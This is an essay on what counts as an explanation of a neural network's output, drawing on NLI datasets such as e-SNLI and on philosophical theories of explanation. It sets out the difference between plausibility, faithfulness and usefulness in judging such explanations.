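# What counts as an explanation of a neural network

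## What is explained, to whom, and in what form

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers set by a training procedure rather than on rules written by a programmer. Anyone who runs the program can see its output, but the reason for that output is much harder to find because no line of code contains it. Researchers have therefore built many methods for explaining networks, and they use "explanation" for very different things: words marked in the input, a sentence of reasons, a chain of facts, a picture of scores laid over the input, or a diagram of the network's internal parts.

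A single prediction can show how much these things differ. In natural language inference, a network receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and outputs one of three labels: entailment if the premise implies the hypothesis, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if it does neither. The "correct" label is the one that people settled on. *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*, from the Stanford NLP Group, gives sample pairs that were each judged by five annotators, who did not always agree. In one pair, the premise describes a smiling costumed woman holding an umbrella, and the hypothesis describes a happy woman in a fairy costume holding one. Three annotators chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction, and the corpus lists the pair as neutral.

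*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of explanation datasets, uses a less disputable pair. The premise is "A white race dog wearing the number eight runs on the track." The hypothesis is "A white race dog runs around his yard." The label is contradiction, and here are three ways to explain it.

| Form | Explanation of the label |
|---|---|
| Highlight | "track" in the premise, "yard" in the hypothesis |
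| Free-text explanation | A race track is not usually in someone's yard. |
| Structured explanation (a chain of facts) | The dog in the premise is on a race track. A race track is not usually in someone's yard. Both sentences describe the same dog at the same moment. A dog cannot be in two places at once. So if the premise is true, the hypothesis is false. |

The free-text sentence comes from a crowd worker. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) showed workers the two sentences and the label, and asked them to mark the essential words and then write why the label holds. For a contradiction, workers had to mark at least one word in each sentence; "track" and "yard" illustrate such marks. The chain of facts is also an illustration and comes from no dataset. It makes explicit an assumption that the worker's sentence leaves out, that both sentences describe the same dog at the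 same moment. Without that assumption, the dog could race in the morning and run around the yard in the evening, and there would be no contradiction.

Nothing inside a network looks like any row of this table. One of the networks that Camburu and colleagues trained on the task, small by current standards, uses a design called InferSent. It turns the premise into a list of 4,096 numbers, *u*, and the hypothesis into another such list, *v*. It joins *u*, *v*, the absolute differences |*u* − *v*| and the element-by-element products *u* ⊙ *v* into one list of 16,384 numbers, and passes that list through three layers of weighted sums. The output is three probabilities, one per label. The weights are the multipliers fixed by training, and the activations are the intermediate numbers computed for a particular input. Anyone who has the network's design, its weights and an input can recompute the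 output exactly and still not know why the label is contradiction, because nothing ties the 300th number in *u* to dogs or to tracks.

Size is only part of the difficulty. In *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020) mention an image network with 62 million parameters, yet they count the Linux operating system's source code as interpretable even though it may overwhelm a developer. They say an explanation has to use terms that people already know from the subject. For language, those terms are words, but the network works on lists of numbers that represent words.

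### Someone explains something to someone

The trouble with weights and activations as an explanation depends partly on who is reading them. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, quotes the psychologist Hilton's remark that "to explain" is a three-place predicate: someone explains something to someone. Miller calls the first person the explainer and the second the explainee.

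In e-SNLI, crowd workers explained labels. The intended audience is less definite. Camburu and colleagues had in mind a user who must judge whether a network is reliable, and they preferred ordinary language to formal language partly because such a user can read it. But the recipient can also be a training procedure. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022) covers methods that use human explanations as extra training material. A good explanation for that purpose is one that improves the network, even though a person might find it unhelpful.

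Miller concludes from the three places that extracting a chain of causes and displaying it is causal attribution, not explanation, even if the person looking at the chain could work out an explanation from it. He adds that, for most AI models, it is unreasonable to expect a lay user to interpret such a chain. A printout of all of InferSent's activations for the race-dog pair would be the extreme case, a complete causal record from which most readers would learn nothing. A saliency map, which colours the parts of an input by how much they supposedly mattered, falls somewhere between such a record and an explanation. Zhang and colleagues regard the map as incomplete because the viewer supplies the missing sentence ("the model made this prediction because it focused on that part"), usually without noticing.

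Explanation depends only partly on who receives it. Whether the word "track" changed the network's output is a fact about the network, whoever asks, but stating that fact fills a gap only for an explainee who doesn't already know it.

### Three things one might want explained

The middle term of the relation, the *something* being explained, causes more confusion than the other two. According to Wiegreffe and Marasović, explanations in machine learning answer the question of why an input "is assigned" its label. The passive verb leaves open whether an annotator or the network assigns the label.

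Suppose both give "contradiction" for the race-dog pair. People may then ask for explanations of three different things. One person may ask why the label is correct. The answer concerns dogs, tracks and yards, and it would be the same if no network existed. Another may ask why this network gave this output, and the answer has to identify which parts of the input and which computations made the probability of contradiction high. A third may ask how the network works in general, over all the pairs it might receive. Camburu and colleagues built e-SNLI around the first kind of question, asking why two sentences stand in a given relation. Miller calls the answer to such a question a justification, which explains why a decision is good without necessarily describing the process that led to it.

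A wrong prediction shows the difference between explaining the correct label and explaining the network's output. In one of the test pairs that Camburu and colleagues print, the premise is that three young men in hoods stand in a quiet street facing the camera, and the hypothesis is that three people wearing hoods pose for a picture. The correct label is entailment, because young men are people, these ones wear hoods, and people who stand facing a camera are normally posing. But the network predicted neutral, and these reasons don't explain why, even if they are all sound.

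This network had an extra component, trained on the crowd workers' sentences, that generated a sentence to go with the predicted label. For the hooded men, it produced a sentence to the effect that men in the middle of a street need not be posing for a picture. Camburu and colleagues infer that the network left out the information "facing the camera" and therefore classified the pair as neutral. That is a reasonable guess, but the generated sentence cannot establish it. The component receives the predicted label as the first word of its output and continues from there, so we should expect it to produce an argument for neutral whatever led the classifier to that label. A more direct check would be to delete "facing the camera" from the premise and see whether the three probabilities change.

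Even when a network's prediction is right, a justification of the label may not explain why the network produced it, though this is harder to notice. In one SNLI pair, the premise is that a man inspects a uniform and the hypothesis is that the man is sleeping. All five annotators agreed that the label is contradiction, and the justification is that a man who is inspecting something is awake. But Camburu and colleagues report that Gururangan and colleagues trained a network on the hypotheses alone, and it labelled 67% of test pairs correctly, where guessing among the three labels would get about a third. It could do this because some words in the corpus occur mostly with one label, as "sleeping" and "nobody" do with contradiction. Such a network can output "contradiction" for the sleeping man without ever receiving the premise on which the justification rests.

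Camburu and colleagues then tested whether networks can produce reasons as easily as labels from the hypothesis alone. One network predicted 66 of the first 100 test labels correctly. Another, trained to generate explanations from the same input, scored 6.83 out of 100, with partial credit for incomplete reasons. So a correct label is weak evidence that the network reached it for anything like the right reason. The experiment doesn't show how far networks with access to both sentences use the same shortcut.

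Human explanations may also fail to describe how a label was reached. The e-SNLI workers received the label together with the sentences, so their explanations don't record how anyone chose it. Tan (2022), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, points out that people can also explain incorrect labels, and cites psychological research in which people's reports of their own mental processes were highly inaccurate. Tan concludes that researchers should be sceptical about using human explanations as the standard for judging a machine's.

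A local explanation covers a network's prediction for a single input, and a global explanation covers the network as a whole. Zhang and colleagues treat these as the ends of a scale, with semi-local explanations of groups of similar inputs in the middle. Miller mostly discusses explanations of particular events, arguing that users lose trust when they cannot understand behaviour they have just observed.

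Having a global or a local explanation does not automatically provide the other. Camburu and colleagues report Dasgupta and colleagues' global finding that classifiers built on InferSent's sentence lists rely largely on simple rules of thumb, such as that a high overlap in words means entailment. The race-dog hypothesis repeats "a white race dog" and "runs" from the premise, so that rule wrongly predicts entailment. If a classifier of this type gets the pair right, something else must have outweighed the overlap, and the global finding does not identify it. A local explanation might identify it as the words "track" and "yard", but would not explain the next pair. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers have tried to build global explanations from many local ones.

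### Where the three forms come from

The rows of the table above are the three forms of explanation that Wiegreffe and Marasović distinguish. A highlight is a subset of the input (words, phrases or sentences) offered as the explanation of a prediction. A free-text explanation is a justification in ordinary sentences, which can use words that are not in the input. A structured explanation is also in natural language but must follow a set format, such as a chain of facts or an inference rule.

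They arrived at this division by sorting 65 existing datasets. Human annotators, who were crowd workers, students, experts or the datasets' own creators, did more than 90% of the collecting, and they mostly wrote or marked justifications of the true label. All but one of the datasets are in English, as far as the two authors know. The scheme is thus a catalogue of what people produce when asked why a correct label is correct. It did not come from a theory of explanation or a study of how networks compute, so there is no particular reason to expect an account of a network's internal parts to fit it.

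Hartmann and Sonntag later adopt the scheme's highlight and free-text forms, and *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) extends it by proposing proofs as a structured form for the same inference task. Tan instead sorts the literature by content. Some explanations convey a mechanism by which the label follows from the text, others give a procedure that a person could follow step by step, and others, including highlights, only point to evidence. In Tan's view evidence alone does not explain, because it leaves out how the evidence leads to the label, so highlights would not count as explanations. The disagreement is about how much the explainee may contribute. For example, "track" and "yard" are enough only for a reader who knows where race tracks are.

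An explanation's form depends only on its format, not on whether it is true. Tan gives an example from e-SNLI in which the premise says that bikers are on a stone road with spectators watching, and the hypothesis says that the bikers are on a stone road. The annotator's explanation was that the spectators imply a bike competition. This is a free-text explanation, but it has no bearing on the label. Such errors are not isolated. When Camburu and colleagues hand-graded 1,000 of the explanations they had collected, they found an error rate of 9.62% overall and 19.55% for entailment pairs.

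An explanation's format does not show what it explains. A worker can highlight "track" and "yard" to show why a label is correct, and a program that analyses a network can highlight the same two words as the ones that drove the network's output. The two highlights look identical. The format also does not show how convincing the highlights are to people (their plausibility) or how accurately they represent the network's own process (their faithfulness).

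The field's general terms are not settled either. Miller equates "interpretability" with "explainability" and treats explanation as one way for an observer to understand a decision. Zhang and colleagues use "interpretability", "explainability" and "understandability" interchangeably. Many researchers also use "interpretation" and "explanation" interchangeably, although Tan cites work by Broniatowski and colleagues that distinguishes interpretation from explainability. Wiegreffe and Marasović write that there is "no all-encompassing definition of explanation" and advise researchers to choose a suitable one for each task, with help from experts in the task's subject or from other fields that study explanation.

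## Competing definitions of explanation

Philosophers have long disagreed about what an explanation is. Some define it only by how it relates to the thing it explains, while others add a condition about the person asking. Machine learning researchers later wrote definitions that split in much the same way.

Four awkward cases help to separate the definitions. Suppose that a network outputs "contradiction" for the race-dog pair, and someone asks why it did so. Here are four possible answers:

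- The complete record: every weight, operation and activation that went into this output.
- The copy: a description of a second network that gives the same output as the first for every possible input, but computes it by other means.
- The restatement: "The network answered 'contradiction' because it classified the pair as a contradiction."
- The unreadable account: a true statement of which causes inside the network made the difference and how, so long and intricate that nobody can follow it.

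The complete record includes everything, even what made no difference. The unreadable account leaves that out but is still too much for anyone to read.

### Derivation from laws

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) starts with the example of a mercury thermometer. When someone plunges it into hot water, the mercury briefly drops before it rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than the glass does. This account combines particular conditions (the tube is glass, it contains mercury, the water is hot) with general laws about heat and expansion, and together they entail that the mercury will drop and then rise.

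Hempel and Oppenheim call the sentence that describes the phenomenon the explanandum, and the sentences that account for it the explanans. If *C*₁, …, *C*ₖ state the conditions, *L*₁, …, *L*ᵣ state the laws and *E* is the explanandum, an explanation is a deduction of *E* from the *C*s and the *L*s. They set four requirements for a sound one:

1. The explanandum follows logically from the explanans.
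2. The explanans contains general laws, and the deduction needs them.
3. The explanans has empirical content, so that observation or experiment could in principle test it.
4. The sentences of the explanans are true.

They considered requiring only strong supporting evidence instead of truth. But then an account could be a correct explanation for years and stop being one when new evidence arrived. They thought it more natural to say that it had never been correct.

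On this view, explanation and prediction have the same structure and differ in whether we already know that *E* happened. Many everyday explanations give too little information to predict the event. For example, someone might say that a car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed, but nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone. Hempel and Oppenheim call such explanations incomplete. Some omit only what is obvious. Some omit less obvious parts that someone could supply, with enough effort, to complete the deduction, as when we say that a lump of sugar disappeared because it was in hot tea. Others only suggest where to look for the rest.

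The crowd worker's sentence "A race track is not usually in someone's yard" is incomplete in this sense. It omits the assumption that both sentences describe the same dog at the same moment. Also, "usually" supports only a probable conclusion, and the 1948 essay covers only laws without exceptions.

The complete record does much better because its weights and operations determine the network's output for any input, so together with this input they entail "contradiction". A list of activations alone would contain no generalisation. A rule need not be disqualified as a law because it covers only one network, since Hempel and Oppenheim count Galileo's rule for bodies falling near the earth's surface as a law, and it concerns a single planet. The unreadable account also passes, because none of the four requirements concerns a reader. The restatement fails the second requirement, since it uses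 no law to get from "contradiction" to "contradiction".

The result for the copy is harder to accept. The second network outputs "contradiction" for this pair, and the two networks agree on every input, so the first network outputs "contradiction" too. The premises are true and testable, and the deduction needs the generalisation about agreement. If we accept that generalisation as a law, the copy explains the output of a network it has nothing to do with.

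### Causes and interventions

A barometer raises the same problem. A falling reading regularly precedes a storm, so one can infer the storm from it. But the reading doesn't explain the storm, because a drop in air pressure causes both.

One response is to require that an explanation identify what produced the event. The philosopher Salmon contrasts this causal conception of explanation with an inferential one, which he associates with Hempel. In a 1984 book, Salmon defends a causal and mechanical theory, on which explaining an event means locating it among the processes that brought it about. On this theory, the copy fails because nothing inside it helped produce the first network's output. The restatement fails too, because it names no process. The complete record and the unreadable account both pass, since mechanisms operate whether or not anyone understands them.

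But a catalogue of processes doesn't show which of them mattered. The complete record may contain thousands of activations that could have been different without any effect on the answer. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, builds relevance into the definition. He considers a long, straight wire with electric charge spread evenly along it. Adding up the contributions of all the small segments gives the strength of the electric field,

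*E* = *λ* / (2π*ε*₀*r*),

where *λ* is the charge per unit of length, *r* is the distance from the wire and *ε*₀ is a constant. This is a deduction from a law, just as Hempel and Oppenheim wanted. What interests Woodward is that it also shows how the field would change under other conditions. Doubling the charge doubles the field, and doubling the distance halves it. The same method gives the field of a coil or a sphere, and it shows that the choice between copper and iron makes no difference.

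Woodward holds that answering a range of "what if things had been different" questions is both necessary and sufficient for explaining something. On his view, an explanation doesn't need a law, only an invariant generalisation, meaning one that continues to hold under at least some interventions on the conditions it mentions. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" fails this test, because putting a penny in the pocket won't turn it into a dime.

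To test whether *X* explains *Y*, an intervention must be the only source of the change in *X* and may affect *Y* only through *X*. It must not change *Y*'s other causes or their influence on *Y*, and it must not be correlated with those causes. Turning a barometer's needle by hand meets these conditions and doesn't produce a storm, so the needle's position doesn't explain the storm. Woodward doesn't require a person to make the change, since a natural process can also meet the conditions.

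Networks are much easier to intervene on than the weather. Anyone with access can replace "track" with "yard" in the premise and run the network again, or overwrite an activation halfway through the computation. But the conditions on interventions still matter. If someone deletes "track" instead of replacing it, the premise ends in "runs on the", and the output may change because of the broken grammar rather than the missing track. The deletion would then affect the output by a second route. Woodward's essay also covers only explanations of regularities and averages. He expects the account to extend to single events but doesn't argue for that in the essay, and an explanation of one output relies on that extension.

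With the weights included, the complete record satisfies Woodward's condition very well, because one can change anything in it and recompute. One can use it to answer many more what-if questions than "track" and "yard" can. Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem* that this kind of result is a problem for interventionists. They can show that high-level explanations, such as those of biology or psychology, are not mistaken, but at least the early versions of their theory apparently cannot show that one is ever better than a fine-grained physical explanation. If so, the theory gives us no reason to prefer two words to InferSent's 16,384 numbers.

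The copy correctly shows what the first network would output if the premise said "yard", because the two networks agree on every input. But it doesn't show what would happen if someone overwrote an activation inside the first network, and altering the copy doesn't change the first network's output. Hitchcock and Woodward argue that the generality that matters for explanation is across other possible states of the system under study, not across other systems. So the input-output pattern the two networks share has explanatory value, but the copy's internal steps have none.

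The restatement gives no information about what the output would have been under other conditions. A similar explanation, "because the two sentences contradict each other", does give some if the network is accurate, since rewriting the sentences so that they agree would usually change the output. The same explanation would be false for the network that never received the premise. If the premise were changed from "a man inspects a uniform" to "a man naps", that network would still output "contradiction" for "the man is sleeping".

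### Why this rather than that

None of the accounts so far gives the person asking any role. Van Fraassen (1980) makes the question central in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, and argues for this partly with a story. A guest having tea on a terrace complains, "Why must that tower have such a long shadow?" The obvious answer cites the tower's height and the position of the sun. The same laws could be used to calculate the height from the length of the shadow, but normally nobody would call that an explanation of the height. Later in the story, though, we learn that the builder may have chosen the height so that the shadow would reach the terrace, in which case the shadow does help to explain the height.

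For van Fraassen, a why-question has three parts: the fact it asks about, a set of alternatives to that fact, and a relation that determines what counts as relevant. The main objection, from Kitcher and Salmon, is that without restrictions on the relevance relation, anything can explain anything. They argue that if van Fraassen adds restrictions, he has to admit that theories can have an objective merit beyond fitting the observations, which he wants to deny.

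Our four cases illustrate this. It seems right that an engineer looking for an arithmetic fault could reasonably regard the complete record as the relevant answer, while most users could not. But unless someone specifies what relevance requires, even the restatement is not clearly excluded.

The set of alternatives has had more influence on research in AI. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), which formally models contrastive questions, names Garfinkel (1981) as apparently the first to argue that explanations are contrastive. Miller finds wide support for this in the social sciences. People ask why one thing happened *rather than* another, even when they don't mention the other. Following the philosopher Lipton, he calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door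 closed, but a poor one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, which being hot would explain equally well.

For the race-dog pair, labeled contradiction, the two natural foils are entailment and neutral. To explain why the label is contradiction rather than entailment, it is enough to say that the dog is in a yard in the hypothesis but not in the premise. Explaining why it is contradiction rather than neutral also requires saying that the dog on the track cannot be in the yard at the same time, because the pair would be neutral if it could.

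The same holds for a network's output. Classifiers usually compute a score *s* for each label and obtain the probabilities by exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum. The ratio of two probabilities therefore depends only on the difference between two scores:

*p*(contradiction) / *p*(neutral) = exp(*s*(contradiction) − *s*(neutral)).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that changing "track" to "yard" in the hypothesis adds 2 to the scores for contradiction and neutral and leaves the score for entailment unchanged. The ratio of contradiction's probability to entailment's is then multiplied by about 7.4, while the ratio of contradiction's probability to neutral's stays the same. The word "yard" therefore helps explain why the output was not entailment, but not why it was not neutral. A single importance score for the word would not show this difference.

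A foil can also make explaining easier, because the explanation needs to give only the difference between the two cases. In Miller's example of a program that classifies arthropods, having six legs explains why the program labelled an image a beetle rather than a spider, although six legs are not enough to make something a beetle. Miller therefore thinks that giving two complete explanations, one for the fact and one for the foil, misses the point. Taking "not P" as the default foil doesn't help much, since explaining why P rather than not P requires all the causes of P.

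Not everyone agrees that there is always a foil. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber also recognise plain questions about a fact, which they say people mostly ask from curiosity and which must be answered with an unbroken causal chain. They associate contrastive questions with surprise.

A counterfactual explanation applies the contrastive idea by giving a change to the input that would have produced a different outcome. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) describes such explanations as embodying Miller's principles, but also examines why they produce adversarial examples in deep networks. These are altered inputs that change the output even though a person would see no reason for it to change, so the contrast can be real but meaningless to the person receiving the explanation.

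Miller also finds that people rarely expect a complete cause. They pick one or two causes from a possibly unlimited number, with predictable biases. The explainer's choice depends on what they think the listener already believes. People also find statistics alone unsatisfying. Someone told that "most pairs with 'sleeping' in the hypothesis are contradictions" will still ask why.

Miller distinguishes displaying causes from explaining, so neither the complete record nor the unreadable account is an explanation by his standard. The restatement also falls short because it offers no cause to select. He is more open to something like the copy, since he proposes that a system keep a separate, more abstract and possibly approximate model of its own decisions solely for explanation. However, this model would record what the system detected and when it made a classification, so a second network full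 of unlabelled numbers would be no improvement on the first.

### Definitions written for machine learning

*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) collects some of the definitions that researchers have proposed specifically for machine learning. Guidotti and colleagues require an explanation to be both an accurate proxy for the decision-maker and comprehensible to humans, so the copy would count if it were simple enough. Mueller and colleagues say that being an explanation depends on an interaction with the learner's knowledge, situation and goals, and is not a property of a text or a diagram.

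Rizzo and colleagues think that these definitions leave the parts of an explanation unclear, and propose two. Evidence is any objective information that comes from the model, and an interpretation assigns a meaning to it. For a model *M*, an input *x* and a prediction *ŷ*, a method *ξ* extracts the evidence *e* and an interpretation *g* turns it into the explanation *E*:

*e* = *ξ*(*x*, *ŷ*, *M*),  *E* = *g*(*e*, *x*, *ŷ*, *M*).

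The result must also answer a why-question from the user.

Attention weights show why it is useful to separate evidence from interpretation. Many language networks represent each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers and combine the lists in a weighted sum, with weights that the network computes for each input. These weights are evidence, and a popular interpretation is that a larger weight marks a more important word. Rizzo and colleagues hold that later research disproved this interpretation, but the weights were still an accurate record of what the network computed. Even a simple linear model needs an interpretation. Its coefficients describe it completely, but a larger coefficient indicates a larger contribution only if the inputs are on comparable scales.

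The interpretation is a hypothesis, so it can be wrong, and Rizzo and colleagues treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. One measure they suggest is

Φ = Σᵢ *ε*ᵢ*φ*ᵢ,

where *ε*ᵢ is how much of step *i* of the computation the evidence bears on, and *φ*ᵢ is how accurately the interpretation describes that step. An explanation with a false interpretation scores badly but remains an explanation.

On this definition, the complete record is the fullest possible evidence but lacks an interpretation. The copy is also only evidence, and Rizzo and colleagues list a decision tree that mimics the original model as an example. It would be true to add that "the two networks respond to inputs in the same way", but false to add that "the first network reasons in these steps". The restatement does not answer the why-question.

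The definition does not seem to settle whether the unreadable account counts as an explanation. The formula does not require the output of *g* to be intelligible, and Rizzo and colleagues treat understandability as a property of how an explanation reaches the user. But they also describe an interpretation as a meaning that human stakeholders attribute to the evidence, and nobody could attribute a meaning to this account as a whole.

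Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, distinguish interpretability from explanation. They define an interpretability method as any approach that extracts insights into a mechanism of a language-processing system. An explanation must also communicate those insights to stakeholders in terms they understand, which includes selecting the relevant ones, putting them in context and presenting them. Their example is SHAP, a feature attribution method that assigns each part of an input a number for its contribution to a prediction. Computing these numbers counts as interpretability, while plotting them and guiding the reader through the plot counts as explanation.

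Calderon and Reichart define "mechanism" broadly, as a process that relates two states of the system, where a state is the data at any stage from the raw text to the final decision. The mechanism may be the whole network or a single layer, and an explanation may cover only one aspect of it. What counts as understandable depends on the stakeholder, so an account of individual neurons may be an explanation for a developer but not for a patient. Calderon and Reichart used a language model to sort roughly 2,000 papers and found that researchers outside language processing rarely used explanations of internal components, which suggests that stakeholders do differ in this way.

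The complete record and the unreadable account therefore provide at most material for an explanation. The restatement contains no insight. The copy could explain how the first network's outputs depend on its inputs, because Calderon and Reichart count the relation between input and output as a mechanism. But someone would have to describe that relation in terms the stakeholder understands, and the copy would not explain any internal mechanism.

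### Does evidence explain?

The distinction between evidence and explanation reappears in Tan's work. He sorts human explanations by content into evidence, procedures and what he calls proximal mechanisms. Proximal mechanisms describe at least part of how the text leads to the label.

In Tan's first example, the claim to check is that the album *No Way Out* was released in 1997. The evidence is one sentence that introduces the album and another in which "it" was released on July 1, 1997. The mechanism is that "it" refers to the album and the date modifies "released", which gives the year. His example of a procedure comes from a different task, deciding whether a text describes two people as married, and relies on the words "and his wife" appearing between the two names.

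The three types of content don't correspond one-to-one with the three forms. The table shows the combinations, using examples for the race-dog pair. All the examples are invented except the crowd worker's sentence about race tracks.

| Form | Proximal mechanism | Evidence | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight | Only if the input itself states the reasoning | "track", "yard" | Only if the input itself states the rule |
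| Free-text explanation | "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." | "The premise says 'track' and the hypothesis says 'yard'." | "If the sentences put the same dog in two places at once, answer 'contradiction'." |
| Structured explanation | A chain of facts from the track to the contradiction | The two locations, listed with no step between them | The same rule in a fixed if-then format |

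A free-text explanation may also contain none of the three. One e-SNLI example pairs the premise that men in green hats appear to be attending a gay pride festival with the hypothesis that men are attending a festival. A worker's explanation, "The men are attending the festival," only repeats the hypothesis.

Tan objects that highlights leave out how the evidence leads to the label. He also holds that everyday explanations are always incomplete, and his own example of a mechanism leaves out the fact that 1997 is a year, so his objection cannot be to incompleteness alone. It must be that highlights include nothing about how the text leads to the label, while a mechanism includes at least part of it.

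This is true of the marks themselves, because two coloured words are not a claim. Someone has to supply the claim, and it depends on the target of explanation. If the target is why the label is correct, the claim is that these words are enough for a reader to see why. The reader still has to work out the reasoning, so the objection stands, although it sometimes matters little. Almost anyone can see how "inspects" and "sleeping" lead to a contradiction. The album example takes slightly more work, and a highlight in a legal or medical text might not help most readers at all.

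If the target is the network's output, the claim is instead that the output would have been different had these words been different. That answers one of Woodward's questions, even though it leaves out how the network got from the words to the output. A burst tyre is informative about an accident for the same reason. So the objection rules out a bare highlight, and a highlight of evidence for the label when the reader cannot connect the two, but not a highlight accompanied by a true claim about what the output depends on.

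Whether a procedure counts as an explanation also depends on what is being explained. Tan notes that psychologists don't regard procedures as explanations, since a person can know how to operate a cash machine without understanding how it works. The rule "If the hypothesis contains 'sleeping', answer 'contradiction'" doesn't explain why a label is correct, but it explains a network's output well if the network has learned exactly that shortcut.

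### Where the definitions disagree

The table gives verdicts only on explanations of why this network gave this output. Tan offers a classification rather than a definition, so the last row applies his requirement that an explanation show how the evidence leads to the label.

| An explanation is … | Complete record | Copy | Restatement | Unreadable account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a deduction from laws | Yes, with the weights | Yes, if the agreement counts as a law | No | Yes |
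| a description of the producing mechanism | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| an answer to what-if questions | Yes, with the weights | For changes to the input only | No | Yes |
| a relevant answer to a question in context | Depends on the question | Depends on the question | Not clearly excluded | Depends on the question |
| a selection of causes for an explainee | No | Only if it is easier to reason about | No | No |
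| evidence plus an interpretation | Evidence only | Evidence only | No | Unclear |
| an insight communicated in understandable terms | No | For inputs and outputs only | No | No |
| a statement of how evidence leads to the label | Only for a reader who can extract it | No | No | No, since it conveys nothing |

The definitions disagree sharply about the unreadable account, but mostly about what to call it. Everyone can accept that the account is true, that it identifies causes and that nobody understands it. It is an explanation by Hempel and Oppenheim's requirements, Miller would call it causal attribution, and for Calderon and Reichart it is the product of an interpretability method. The choice of name changes nothing observable about the network, but it could matter in practice. Calderon and Reichart mention the "right to explanation" associated with the GDPR, the European Union's data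 protection law. A company that handed over the unreadable account would satisfy such a right under one definition but not another.

Whether a false explanation still counts as an explanation is also largely a matter of wording. Rizzo and colleagues would call it unfaithful, and Hempel and Oppenheim would say it had never been a correct explanation, but they would agree on what is wrong with it.

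The dispute over the complete record is partly substantive. A good selection of causes can include a general claim that no single entry in the record states, for instance that the output would have been the same for a dog of any colour. A short explanation can therefore be more than a worse version of the record for readers with limited time. One could derive the general claim from the weights by running the network on many altered inputs. Until someone does, the record does not settle whether the claim is true, just as a list of every atom in Woodward's wire would not show that copper and iron are interchangeable.

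The disagreement about the copy is the most clearly substantive, because an experiment can expose the difference. If a researcher overwrites an activation in the first network, the effect can't be reliably predicted from the copy's internal steps. Studying the copy is enough for someone who only wants to know how the outputs depend on the inputs, but someone who uses it to repair the first network may change the wrong part. If both networks are trained further, their outputs may also start to differ, because training changes the weights and the two networks have different ones.

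## Plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness

An account of a neural network can qualify as an explanation and still be a bad one. Researchers judge explanations mainly by their plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it represents the process that produced the output. Usefulness is how much it helps someone do something else, such as catch a wrong answer or repair the network.

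An explanation can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, a network that relies on the "sleeping" shortcut may give the correct label for the man who inspects a uniform. "A man who is inspecting something is awake" is a convincing explanation, but it is false and would mislead a developer looking for shortcuts. "The word 'sleeping' was enough" is true and would help the developer, although anyone who assumes that the network compares the two sentences may find it hard to believe. The unreadable account is also true, but it is neither convincing nor useful. An explanation can even be convincing and true without being useful. If another network did rely on "inspects" and "sleeping", most users would learn nothing from a highlight of those two words that they couldn't see by reading the pair.

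### Useful explanations that are false

A false explanation can be useful if it helps people tell when a network is wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a hypothetical system that explains a network's outputs with saliency maps (also called heat maps). The system marks random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong.

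Suppose the network classifies 100 film reviews as positive or negative and gets 80 right. Users who always accept its output will also get 80 right. Users who accept the output when the marked words look sensible, and reverse it when the marks fall on commas, will get all 100 right. Yet the heat maps are false, except by coincidence, because the marks have nothing to do with what influenced the network.

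The example is extreme, since the system has to detect when the network is wrong. But Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any correlation between how plausible the explanations are and how often the network is right will improve users' performance. Such a correlation could easily arise by accident. A component that writes explanations might produce clumsier sentences for unusual inputs, where the network might also make more mistakes. So when researchers measure how well people do a task with a network's help, as Feng and Boyd-Graber did with trivia questions, they learn whether the explanations are useful but not whether they are faithful.

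The difference between plausibility and faithfulness matters most when someone relies on an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reasoned. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

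### Why people cannot rate faithfulness

If users' performance can't measure faithfulness, one might ask people to read the explanations and rate them. Jacovi and Goldberg reject this too. Their argument is brief, and its first and third steps are implicit:

1. To judge whether an explanation is faithful, one has to compare it with the process that produced the output.
2. People don't know that process. If they did, they wouldn't need the explanation.
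3. So they compare the explanation with something else, mainly their own idea of how to reach the answer.
4. That comparison measures plausibility.

They add that, for similar reasons, nobody can supply a set of correct explanations to score a method against.

They argue against gold labels (the correct labels) on the premise that a method should explain wrong outputs as well as right ones. A gold label is the answer the network should have given, so an evaluation that relies on it favours explanations that fit human expectations. For the three hooded men, the gold label was entailment but the network answered neutral. A faithful explanation has to account for "neutral", so it would probably be a poor match for a person's reasons for entailment.

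A network can depart far from what people expect, as Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) show in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*. They trained a network to answer multiple-choice questions about a document, and it got 65.7% right. When they replaced each question with an empty string, the network gave the same answer as before in 64.0% of cases, although random choice among the four options would match only about a quarter of the time. The questions may still have had some influence when they were present, but most people would mark them as essential and might reject a faithful explanation that gave them little weight. However, Ju and colleagues accept that if a method that never used any human explanations produces similar ones, the similarity probably comes from the network.

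The second step of Jacovi and Goldberg's argument is the weakest. It holds for most networks in ordinary use, but researchers can build or alter a network so that they know at least part of its process. *AttributionLab* (2023) tests feature attribution methods on networks designed so that the right attributions are known in advance. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) edits language models to create pairs of explanations in which one should be more faithful than the other. For example, if a model answers "no" to "Is Rihanna a researcher?" because it has stored the fact that she is a singer, an explanation that cites her singing is more faithful than one that cites her album sales.

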